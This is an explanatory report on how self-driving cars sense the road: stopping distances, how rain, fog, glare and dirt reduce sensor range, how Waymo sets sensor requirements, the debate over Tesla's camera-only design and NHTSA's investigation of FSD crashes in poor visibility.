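A response time of 0.5 seconds is quick. With the brake delays in the European rules, the brakes use about half of it, which leaves about a quarter of a second to detect the obstacle and decide to brake. A camera running at ten frames a second takes two or three pictures in that time.

The braking rate depends mostly on grip and can't exceed the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) puts the coefficient at 0.7 to 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 on wet or icy asphalt. The rates below correspond to coefficients of about 0.7, 0.4 and 0.15.

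| Road | Braking rate | Stop from 105 km/h (65 mph) | Stop from 40 km/h (25 mph) | Highest speed with 50 m of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 75 m | 15 m | 83 km/h |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 120 m | 21 m | 65 km/h |
| Icy | 1.5 m/s² | 296 m | 47 m | 41 km/h |

For the last column, set the stopping distance equal to the sensing range R and solve for speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

Ice roughly quadruples the sensor range that a car needs at freeway speed, and a downhill slope increases it further. On a 5% descent, gravity cancels about 0.5 of the 1.5 m/s² of deceleration available on ice, so the stopping distance from 105 km/h increases from 296 to about 430 metres.

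A car that can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead on a wet road can drive safely at about 65 km/h (40 mph), but only if its software uses the correct range. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heavy rain that cuts a camera's range from 100 metres to 20. On a wet road, that lowers the safe speed from 95 km/h to 39 km/h. A car that stays at 95 km/h covers 13 of the 20 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits a stationary obstacle at about 91 km/h. Until the obstacle is within 20 metres, the software reports an empty road, because the camera produces the same data as it would if there were no obstacle.

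A car that slows down when its sensor range shrinks therefore needs degradation detection, which identifies when the car's sensing has worsened. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) likewise calls for "self perception" as part of a vehicle's safety concept.

### What the range refers to

A sensor's range figure means little unless it specifies the object being detected. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists a roof-mounted lidar with a range of 120 metres for a target that reflects 80% of the light, but only 50 metres for one that reflects 10%, as dark clothing might. Newer units do much better. The lidar that Smith and colleagues tested has a stated range of 220 metres for a 10% target.

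*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends that a perception requirement specify the detection range for each scenario and limits on uncertainty and timing. The requirement should also cover features that make an object hard to perceive, such as clothing, lighting and partial occlusion. For example, a requirement for a wet freeway could be to detect a person in dark clothes 120 metres away at dusk within a quarter of a second.

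Cars need sensor range for crossing roads as well as for stopping. A slow-moving car that takes 6 seconds to cross a road where traffic moves at 80 km/h needs a clear view of 133 metres to each side. An ODD without such crossings would need much less range from the side sensors.

### From range to resolution

At 120 metres, an object half a metre wide spans 0.24 degrees. A camera whose image is 3,840 pixels wide and covers 120 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, so the object is about 8 pixels wide. At 296 metres, the stopping distance on ice, it is 3 pixels wide. Eight pixels may be enough to detect the object but could easily be too few to tell a child from a bin bag.

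A lens that covers 30 degrees instead of 120 would put 31 pixels on the object, but the car would then need more cameras to cover the same area. A chip with twice as many pixels in each direction avoids the need for more cameras, but produces four times as many pixels to process.

Lidar has the same problem, and it measures fewer points. The roof-mounted lidar that Bijelic and colleagues describe has rows of laser beams a third to half a degree apart, so an object half a metre tall at 120 metres can fall between two rows and return nothing.

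Radar has much coarser angular resolution. The narrowest angle an antenna can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 4 mm wavelength and a 10 cm antenna, that is 2.3 degrees, or nearly 5 metres across at a distance of 120 metres. Such a radar can measure a stopped car's distance and speed well but may not be able to determine which lane the car is in. A wider antenna array narrows the angle.

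### Darkness and glare

A camera depends on light from other sources. At night much of that light comes from the headlights, and it weakens with the square of distance, so a pedestrian at 120 metres receives a sixteenth of the light that falls on one at 30. Because light varies randomly, the signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to the square root of the light, here to a quarter. The pedestrian also covers fewer pixels at the longer distance.

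Glare adds unwanted light. In the camera model of Ponn, Müller and Diermeyer (2020), in *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles*, the ratio of signal to noise in direct sun is

S = N / (N_noise + N_sun)

where N is the number of electrons that light from the object releases in the chip, N_noise is the ordinary noise, and N_sun counts the electrons that direct sunlight releases. The pedestrian is as bright as before, but a large N_sun swamps her signal. A chip that can handle a wider range of brightness would record more of the contrast.

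Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness hardly affects them. Smith and colleagues note that direct sunlight can still disturb a lidar when the sun appears close to the target. Radar doesn't have this problem, but in highly reflective surroundings its waves can reach the sensor by several paths and produce "ghost" objects that aren't there (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*).

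### Fog and rain

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate the effect on a camera with a standard formula:

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β increases with the density of the fog. As d grows, the object fades into the grey of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. When visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast.

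A lidar pulse must travel through the fog to an object and back. If the object is 50 metres away in the same fog, the fog removes 95% of the light over the round trip, in addition to the normal loss with distance. Droplets close to the car also reflect some of the pulse, so the lidar may record the fog instead of the object.

Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars in a French fog chamber, using a target that reflected 90% of the light. When visibility fell below 40 metres, the lidars detected the target only at distances well below 25 metres. Even with a full 25 metres of range, a car on a wet road could go no faster than 44 km/h and still stop in time. The lidars tested are old by now, and current ones may well have more range in fog, but fog still weakens their light on the way to the target and back.

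Radar waves are about 4 mm long, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. The waves pass droplets that small with almost no loss, so Panwar and colleagues leave the radar data in their simulated fog unchanged. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) does the same for both fog and rain, citing studies that found negligible effects.

That assumption is doubtful in heavy rain. Raindrops can be several millimetres across, about as large as the radar's wavelength, and they absorb and scatter the signal much more. Smith and colleagues, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, observed fixed targets outdoors for more than two years. In rain of over 100 mm an hour, with some hail, the radar return from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, or 99%. Because radar returns weaken with the fourth power of distance, moving the target to about 550 metres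 would have the same effect.

Such downpours are rare. The line that Smith and colleagues fitted to their data implies a loss of about 30% in rain of 10 mm an hour, equivalent to moving the target only 9% further away. Treating radar as robust is therefore reasonable for most rain. But a simulation that treats it as robust in every downpour will overestimate how well the car performs in the heaviest rain, when the camera and lidar are also at their weakest.

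Lidar figures for rain and fog are harder to apply. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites road measurements in which fog and snow cut lidar range by 25%, but the experimenters had no accurate record of how thick the fog was, so an engineer can't turn that number into an operating limit. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (2026), a review of sensor designs, argues that the claim that a sensor "works in rain" is incomplete without details such as intensity, droplet size, distance and target material.

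### Dirt and droplets

Water on a sensor can degrade its performance as much as rain in the air. On 20 October 2022, the British test site had a cloudburst, followed by hours of light rain at less than 7 mm an hour. During the light rain, droplets on the window in front of the camera sometimes blurred its image more than the heavy rain had. All three types of sensor also took time to recover after the heavy rain passed, probably because the windows and targets were still wet.

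Surface water and dirt can also weaken radar. During a fog in March 2022, radar returns weakened over several hours even though visibility stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water collecting on the targets and the sensor. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (Kang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that moist dust clings to a vertical surface more persistently than water alone. A radar behind a dirty bumper may therefore perform badly even on a clear day.

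### Two sensor suites in sun and shade

Since each type of sensor has different weaknesses, a car can combine several types. Ponn and colleagues modelled two suites based on commercially available cars. The mixed suite has five cameras, five radars and a lidar. The other relies mainly on cameras, with one radar and no lidar. Both also have short-range ultrasonic sensors. In the model, the car with the sensors approaches a motorway bend while another car drives ahead in the right-hand lane. The table shows the total length of the other car's path over which each suite would detect it with a given probability.

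| Probability of detection | Mixed suite, normal | Camera-heavy suite, normal | Mixed suite, direct sun | Camera-heavy suite, direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73 m | 50 m | 73 m | 0 m |
| At least 80% | 148 m | 159 m | 148 m | 89 m |
| At least 50% | 169 m | 237 m | 169 m | 119 m |

In normal conditions, the camera-heavy suite does better than the mixed suite at the two lower thresholds and has much smaller blind spots around the car (0.8 square metres against 4.2). When the sun shines from the front right, the mixed suite's figures don't change, but the camera-heavy suite's 80% figure drops by almost half, to less than the 120 metres a car needs to stop from 105 km/h on a wet road.

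That last result is probably too good. In the model, glare affects only cameras, though real sunlight can also disturb lidar. Ponn and colleagues took sensor properties from data sheets, included only one other vehicle and left out the software that interprets the data. They also combined the sensors with the formula

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

so two sensors that each detect an object 80% of the time reach 96% together, which holds only if they miss objects independently. The exact distances therefore deserve little trust. The change in ranking is more credible, because it follows from one suite's heavy dependence on light. An engineer should test each suite in the conditions most likely to defeat it, and those conditions differ between the two.

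### Can a weather limit define safe sensing?

An ODD could in principle set a limit for each kind of weather, such as rain of up to 50 mm an hour. Smith and colleagues built their test site partly to find out whether such limits would work, and the results were discouraging. Even with five instruments measuring raindrops on a site about 250 metres long, the rainfall rate was uncertain by up to 20 mm an hour in the cloudburst. With that uncertainty, a car would have to stop at a reading of 30 mm an hour to be sure of staying within a limit of 50. A car in service would depend on weather radar, which is coarser and less accurate than the site's instruments.

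A rainfall limit would also not account for the droplets on the camera window. Smith and colleagues conclude that a car relying on weather data alone would need very conservative limits, but might safely drive in a wider range of weather if it could assess its own sensors. Their sensors were stationary in a grassy field, without spray from other vehicles, so conditions on the road are probably harder to predict than their results suggest.

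A self-driving system also has difficulty judging how well its own sensors are working. A simple monitor might count the points that a lidar returns from a known object. Such a monitor would have registered an improvement in fog at the test site, where the number of points on one target rose while the reflections weakened, perhaps because the wet surface scattered more light.

A better method might be to record the distance at which the car first detects objects on its map. If it normally detects a road sign at 150 metres but now detects it only at 60, the range has probably shrunk. Road signs are large and reflective, so the range for a pedestrian in a dark coat could be even shorter. On an empty rural road, there may be no mapped objects to check against, and the car would have to assume a short range and slow down.

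### How Waymo sets its requirements

Waymo's *Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a process much like the calculations above. Waymo breaks down the driving manoeuvres in an ODD and derives sensor requirements from them, such as forward range. Highway driving requires a longer forward range than residential streets with a 25 mph maximum. One set of hardware can meet both requirements, but Waymo checks it against the ODD in which the car will drive.

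Waymo also requires the car to detect a failed sensor and then either end the trip safely or have enough other sensors to continue. Outsiders can check Waymo's method but not the sensor ranges it requires, because it doesn't publish them.

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, plus microphones that pick up sirens. When Waymo introduced it in August 2024, it gave a range of up to 500 metres and said that it builds large margins into the sensors for bad weather. That range is longer than the 296 metres needed to stop on ice, but "up to" leaves open which objects the sensors can detect at 500 metres and in what weather. At that distance, an object half a metre wide spans less than 0.06 degrees.

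Much of Waymo's design is meant to keep the sensors clean. The cameras have built-in cleaning systems, and Waymo can fit different cleaning equipment for colder cities. If a camera's view is limited, the vehicle relies on lidar and radar.

Snow in the air reflects laser pulses, while snow on the ground hides lane markings and reduces grip. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, the company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also tests loss of traction on closed courses and simulates rarer events.

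The software tries to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Cars share these measurements with the rest of the fleet in the same city. This could be valuable because wheel slip reveals poor traction only once the car is on that stretch of road, when it may already be going too fast. A car with a sensor range of 120 metres should drive no faster than about 65 km/h on ice.

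Waymo gives no results from these tests, such as how often the software mistakes ice for wet asphalt. That mistake would make the software calculate a stopping distance from freeway speed of 120 metres instead of 296.

### Showing that fewer sensors are enough

According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the sixth-generation system has about 42% fewer sensors than the fifth and less than half as many cameras. The survey describes this as getting redundancy from more capable sensors rather than extra ones. The safety case then depends more on each sensor monitoring itself and on cross-checks between different types of sensor.

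Higher resolution partly justifies the reduction in cameras. Waymo's new cameras have 17 megapixels, about twice as many as an 8-megapixel camera, so each can cover about twice the area in the same detail. Fewer sensors also mean fewer lenses to clean and fewer units to keep aligned. But each camera now covers more of the surroundings. If 13 cameras shared a full circle equally, each would cover about 28 degrees, compared with less than 14 before. One splash of mud can therefore block twice as much of the camera view, leaving a wider gap for the lidars and radars to cover.

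A maker could begin its demonstration by showing which sensors meet the required range and resolution for every direction, object and type of weather in the ODD. It would then repeat this with each sensor removed. If the car can't detect a crossing pedestrian at the necessary distance with one camera blocked, it has to slow down or stop when that camera fails, and the maker has to show that it does.

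Recorded data can make tests of sensor faults more realistic. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines that imitate sensor faults, including glare and ice, at four levels of severity. Engineers can apply them to recordings and measure how much later the car detects each object. The routines imitate only the symptoms of a fault, so a maker would still need to compare some of them with the effects of real mud and ice.

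The maker could also drive with both suites on one car and compare the distances at which they first detect the same objects. But it could take years to collect enough data in the worst natural weather. At the British site, visibility was below 1,000 metres for 206 hours in more than two years, or about 1% of the time, and there were very few cases of extreme fog. The maker would therefore also have to test in fog chambers and artificial rain, where the droplets are less realistic.

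A safety record built with older sensors is limited evidence of how new ones will perform. When Waymo announced in February 2026 that driverless operation of its sixth-generation system would begin, it cited nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, which had been driven by cars with earlier sensors. Those miles are good evidence of the company's experience and of any software that carried over, but they can't show how the new system performs when slush covers one of its 13 cameras.

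Tesla's camera-only design takes the reduction in sensors much further, but the same questions apply to any set of sensors. A maker could answer many of them by publishing the distances at which its car detects a few standard objects, such as a dark-clothed pedestrian and a fallen tyre, in clear air, low sun, fog and heavy rain. Anyone with the stopping-distance formula could then work out how fast the car can safely drive in each condition.

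## Driving with cameras alone: the arguments and the US investigation of Tesla

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, that uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. Tesla's driverless Cybercab also relies on cameras. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, the company removed the forward radar from its cars in May 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade chief executive Elon Musk to keep radar.

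### The case for cameras alone

People drive by sight, without radar or lidar, and signs, brake lights and lane markings are designed for human eyes. If a person can drive safely with two eyes, a computer with cameras facing every direction should in principle be able to do the same.

Tesla's supporters also argue that extra sensors can mislead. Musk told Electrek that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. This sounds odd, because a second measurement doesn't erase the first, but the software has to combine the two. If the errors are random and independent, the best weighted average of two distance measurements has an error of

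σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the errors of the two sensors. The result is always smaller than either error alone, but only if the software gives each sensor the right weight (all figures here are invented):

| | Camera error | Radar error | Combined, right weights | Combined, wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2 m | 6 m | 1.9 m | 3.2 m, if the software trusts both equally |
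| Fog | 20 m | 6 m | 5.7 m | 18 m, if the software keeps its clear-air weights |

In clear air, this radar improves the estimate by about 10 centimetres at best, and makes it more than a metre worse if the software gives its readings too much weight. Musk could therefore be right about ordinary driving with a poor radar. In fog, the same radar cuts the error by more than two-thirds, provided the software detects that the cameras have become less accurate.

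Radar can also report objects that aren't there. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both, while requiring both to agree means the car misses any obstacle that either one misses. False braking may do fairly little harm, though. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

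Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car, so Tesla can also collect similar images from millions of vehicles. In a post quoted by NHTSA, Tesla said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is about 200 million miles a day. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 100 million miles would come up about twice a day. A company with a few thousand robotaxis can't match that mileage, which matters because learned perception tends to be weakest in rare situations.

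Finally, the software can slow down when it can't see far, as a sensible driver does. Tesla reportedly tuned speed control for bad weather in FSD version 15, released in November 2026. This claim comes from 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what the software does.

### The case against

The fact that people drive by sight shows that it is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular camera behind a windscreen sees well enough. A driver facing a low sun can lower the visor, move their head or shade their eyes, yet people still crash in glare and fog. A developer who wants a car to be safer than a human driver therefore has a reason to add sensors that people lack.

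If glare from a low sun washes a pedestrian out of every camera image, more data doesn't help much. Extra cameras facing the same way don't help much either, because the same glare can blind them all, but it doesn't affect radar.

Musk has conceded part of this. He told Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replied that high-definition radars were already available, and he didn't respond. The disagreement is therefore about whether the radar a carmaker can buy is good enough and whether the software can combine it properly with the cameras. The answer could change as the hardware improves.

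The most serious objection to driving with cameras alone is that the car has to use its images to detect that those same images have become worse. This would be a problem even if cameras were enough in good conditions. If a radar tracks a car ahead while the cameras show an empty road, the software can infer that one of them is wrong. Even a radar too coarse to steer by could therefore reveal that the cameras are failing.

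### From four crashes to nine

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed its degradation detection when it dropped radar and began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. It sent the function to new and existing cars as a software update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to its degradation detection the next day. NHTSA gives both dates but does not claim that one event caused the other.

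NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then the case covered nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA also planned to analyse six recent incidents that might be related.

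The alleged defect changed as well. In 2024 NHTSA described it as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. Under the 2026 description, a car isn't defective merely because it has no radar. Tesla could in principle remedy the alleged defect with better detection and earlier warnings, and keep cameras as the only sensors.

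In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update begun in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This doesn't mean the update would have prevented those three, and Tesla identified no possible effect on the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

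The true number of crashes could be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. These limits also weaken the argument from fleet data, because Tesla can't learn systematically from crashes it can't reliably find. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's delayed crash reports, partly to check whether any were still outstanding. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more deaths in federal records, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn about the causes.

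NHTSA also can't work out a meaningful crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. It would need to know how far drivers used FSD in glare, fog and dust, and how often people driving without it crash in the same conditions. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but those figures don't separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear weather.

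### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

A crash counts under the letter of 2 July if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 417 metres in that time, so the count can include crashes in which the driver took over, or FSD switched off, well before impact.

NHTSA asks Tesla for the detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, and for the density of the fog or other obscurant where Tesla knows it. If Tesla hasn't measured the distances, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

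The agency also wants to know which conditions the system recognises while staying engaged, which ones make it hand control back, and which it "cannot recognize". The last group is the most important for safety because in those conditions the car won't slow down or warn the driver, however well Tesla has designed those responses.

Another request concerns "direct photon-count", a capability that Tesla announced on an earnings call in April 2025. NHTSA reports Tesla's claim that this capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare in the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests that the software works from the camera chip's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This would preserve small differences in brightness.

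Raw readings could help a lot, within limits. If sunlight releases 10,000 electrons in one pixel, that number varies randomly by about its square root, or 100, so a pedestrian who changes the reading by 500 stands out, but one who changes it by 50 doesn't. If the pixel can hold only 10,000 electrons, it is already full and records neither change. Raw readings also can't restore light that fog or dust has blocked. NHTSA asks which cars have the update, how it performed in tests, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

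The request that has attracted the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments.

The document's contents are not public. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the title doesn't show what tests Tesla ran, which radar it used, or whether other engineers at the company found the argument convincing.

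Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. Answers to the questions about detection distances and unrecognised conditions were still due in August. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the distances may never become public. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

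### Why a warning can fail

A driver travelling at 105 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 134 metres to stop. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 4.6 seconds, so the driver needs at least that much warning to stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. A warning one second before impact comes too late for the driver even to start braking.

The system has to warn the driver when the camera's range falls below the stopping distance, even if the road ahead is empty. It can't wait until the software detects an obstacle, because in these conditions the software may never detect one. In thick fog the driver can't see much further than the camera, so the car also has to slow down. NHTSA asks what braking or steering the system performs before or as it hands over control.

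Frequent warnings on an empty road are annoying, however, and drivers learn to ignore them. Take 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them in degraded visibility (the figures are again invented):

| Setting | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 198 |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 20 |

With the sensitive setting, about two-thirds of the warnings are false. The strict setting removes nine-tenths of these false warnings but misses six times as many degraded minutes.

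NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla faces this trade-off. The agency asks for correct and false detections, decision thresholds and training images for two versions of Tesla's Vision Failsafe function. It asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting, which matters because a developer who trusts the cameras more might let the system warn less often. It also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. Uber accepted a similar trade-off in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

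In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who has looked away can miss a silent yellow message, so the change appears to have weakened the warning for the drivers who most needed it. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA has asked the company for its reasoning and any tests.

Public statements by Tesla and Musk may also influence drivers. The letter lists 15 of them, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions". Musk made the second claim in reply to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene. The evidence against the warnings is stronger than the evidence against the choice of sensors, because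 the agency found late or missing alerts directly in the crashes it reviewed.

### What carries over to the Cybercab

The investigation covers supervised cars, and the Cybercab isn't on its list of models. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

NHTSA opened a separate query, AQ26002, the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns the data and process behind Tesla's declaration that the car meets federal safety standards, not whether cameras are enough. Among other things, NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply. Tesla holds that rules about manual controls don't apply to the Cybercab, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches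 Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox instead obtained an exemption, according to Bode (2026) in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*.

Glare and fog affect a camera in the same way whether or not the car has a driver. The findings about warnings don't apply to a driverless car, because it has no driver to warn. The car has to detect that its cameras are degraded and then slow down or stop by itself, so failing to detect this could be more serious. A remote operator may not be able to help if they see the road through the same cameras.

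The nine crashes can't show how often a Cybercab would fail, because they involved cars with different generations of hardware and software, and Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD.

Tesla can also make the task easier by limiting where the Cybercab drives. In September a rider's 10-minute trip took 70 minutes because the car couldn't use highways, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026). Staying off highways keeps speeds lower, which reduces the distance its cameras need to see. Tesla's Austin service also used to stop at 11 p.m. but now runs around the clock, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Loynds connects the curfew with poor visibility at night, though Tesla could have had other reasons for it.

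### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

By mid-November NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes, four involving driverless cars in Austin and four involving cars with a human supervisor, a steering wheel and pedals. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* puts the driverless cars' speed at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph) in all four crashes. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to hospital treatment, but Webtekno says both injury crashes happened during faster tests with a driver.

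The incidents that Loynds describes include a pothole, a kerb and a rear-end collision caused by another vehicle. Loynds doesn't mention glare, fog or dust in describing them, so these incidents are poor evidence for or against camera-only driving in bad visibility.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025, before the Cybercab, using Model Y cars with safety monitors on board. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles by February 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The analyst Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 24 crashes of fully driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026, or about one every 83,000 miles.

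Motorhead argues that safety is getting worse, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the overall driverless crash rate is lower than the earlier rate with monitors, and a growing fleet would have more crashes even if each car drove as well as before. Without monthly mileage, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

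A single month can also make the record look better than it is. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) points out that in both incidents filed for mid-June to mid-July, another driver hit a stationary Tesla, but nine crashes followed in August.

Raw incident counts are an even worse way to compare Tesla with Waymo. In mid-2026 Electrek counted 18 reported incidents for Tesla and about 697 for Waymo, which had roughly 3,000 robotaxis and more than 500,000 paid trips a week. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether a human was driving. Waymo does provide its driverless mileage. Comparisons with ordinary drivers are also difficult, because robotaxi reports include contacts as slight as one at 0.4 mph, which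 many people would never report.

Five of Tesla's crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Motorhead, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Loynds notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is to be expected, since the reports contain only crashes. They don't include the number of uneventful takeovers, which is the figure that matters.

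Even perfectly measured crash rates wouldn't isolate the effect of cameras, because Tesla and Waymo differ in their software, maps, streets and remote operations as well as their sensors. Some possible dangers also have little to do with radar. For example, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opens a review of a petition that alleges Tesla robotaxis drive too fast near schools but reports no crashes.

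### Evidence that could settle the hardware question

Radar would plausibly have helped in some of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. In these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and radar usually detects large metal objects like vehicles well in glare or fog. But NHTSA has published no test showing that radar would have prevented any particular crash. If the radar was too coarse to show which lane a stopped car was in, the software might have ignored the radar signal to avoid braking unnecessarily.

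Tesla may already have better evidence. It built cars with radar until 2021, and NHTSA has asked for its validation work in reduced visibility from before and after the change. The most useful comparison would be how far away the same model first detected a vehicle ahead with and without radar, in equally bad glare or fog. A large drop in that distance after 2021 would be strong evidence that removing radar reduced the safety margin. Tesla could reply that its camera software has since improved, but it would have to show that current cars detect vehicles at least as far away as the old ones did with radar.

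## Validating computers, power and sensors against physical failure

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns cameras impaired by glare, fog or dust. Cameras, the computer that processes their images and the wiring that powers them can also break. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over when one of these parts fails, so its makers have to show that dangerous failures are rare and that the car can still stop safely after one.

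### How hardware fails

Some faults develop slowly. Heat and electric current wear down the transistors and connections in a chip, and engineers usually model the effect of heat with the Arrhenius equation:

AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

AF is how many times faster the chip ages at temperature T₂ than at T₁ (both in kelvin), k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the wear process. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 85°C ages about eight times as fast as one at 55°C.

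Vibration cracks solder joints and loosens mounts. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 120 metres away appears about 2 metres to the side of its true position, more than half the width of a typical lane. The camera still sends sharp images, so a check that only tests for a signal doesn't detect the fault.

Other faults are momentary. A particle from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping large AI training runs going despite faults, also lists shrinking transistors and low operating voltages as causes. A flipped bit may have no effect, crash the program, or silently produce a wrong result. Bit flips are more common at high altitude. Texas Instruments calculates its chips' failure rates using the neutron exposure at sea level in New York, but a car in Denver is exposed to several times as many neutrons.

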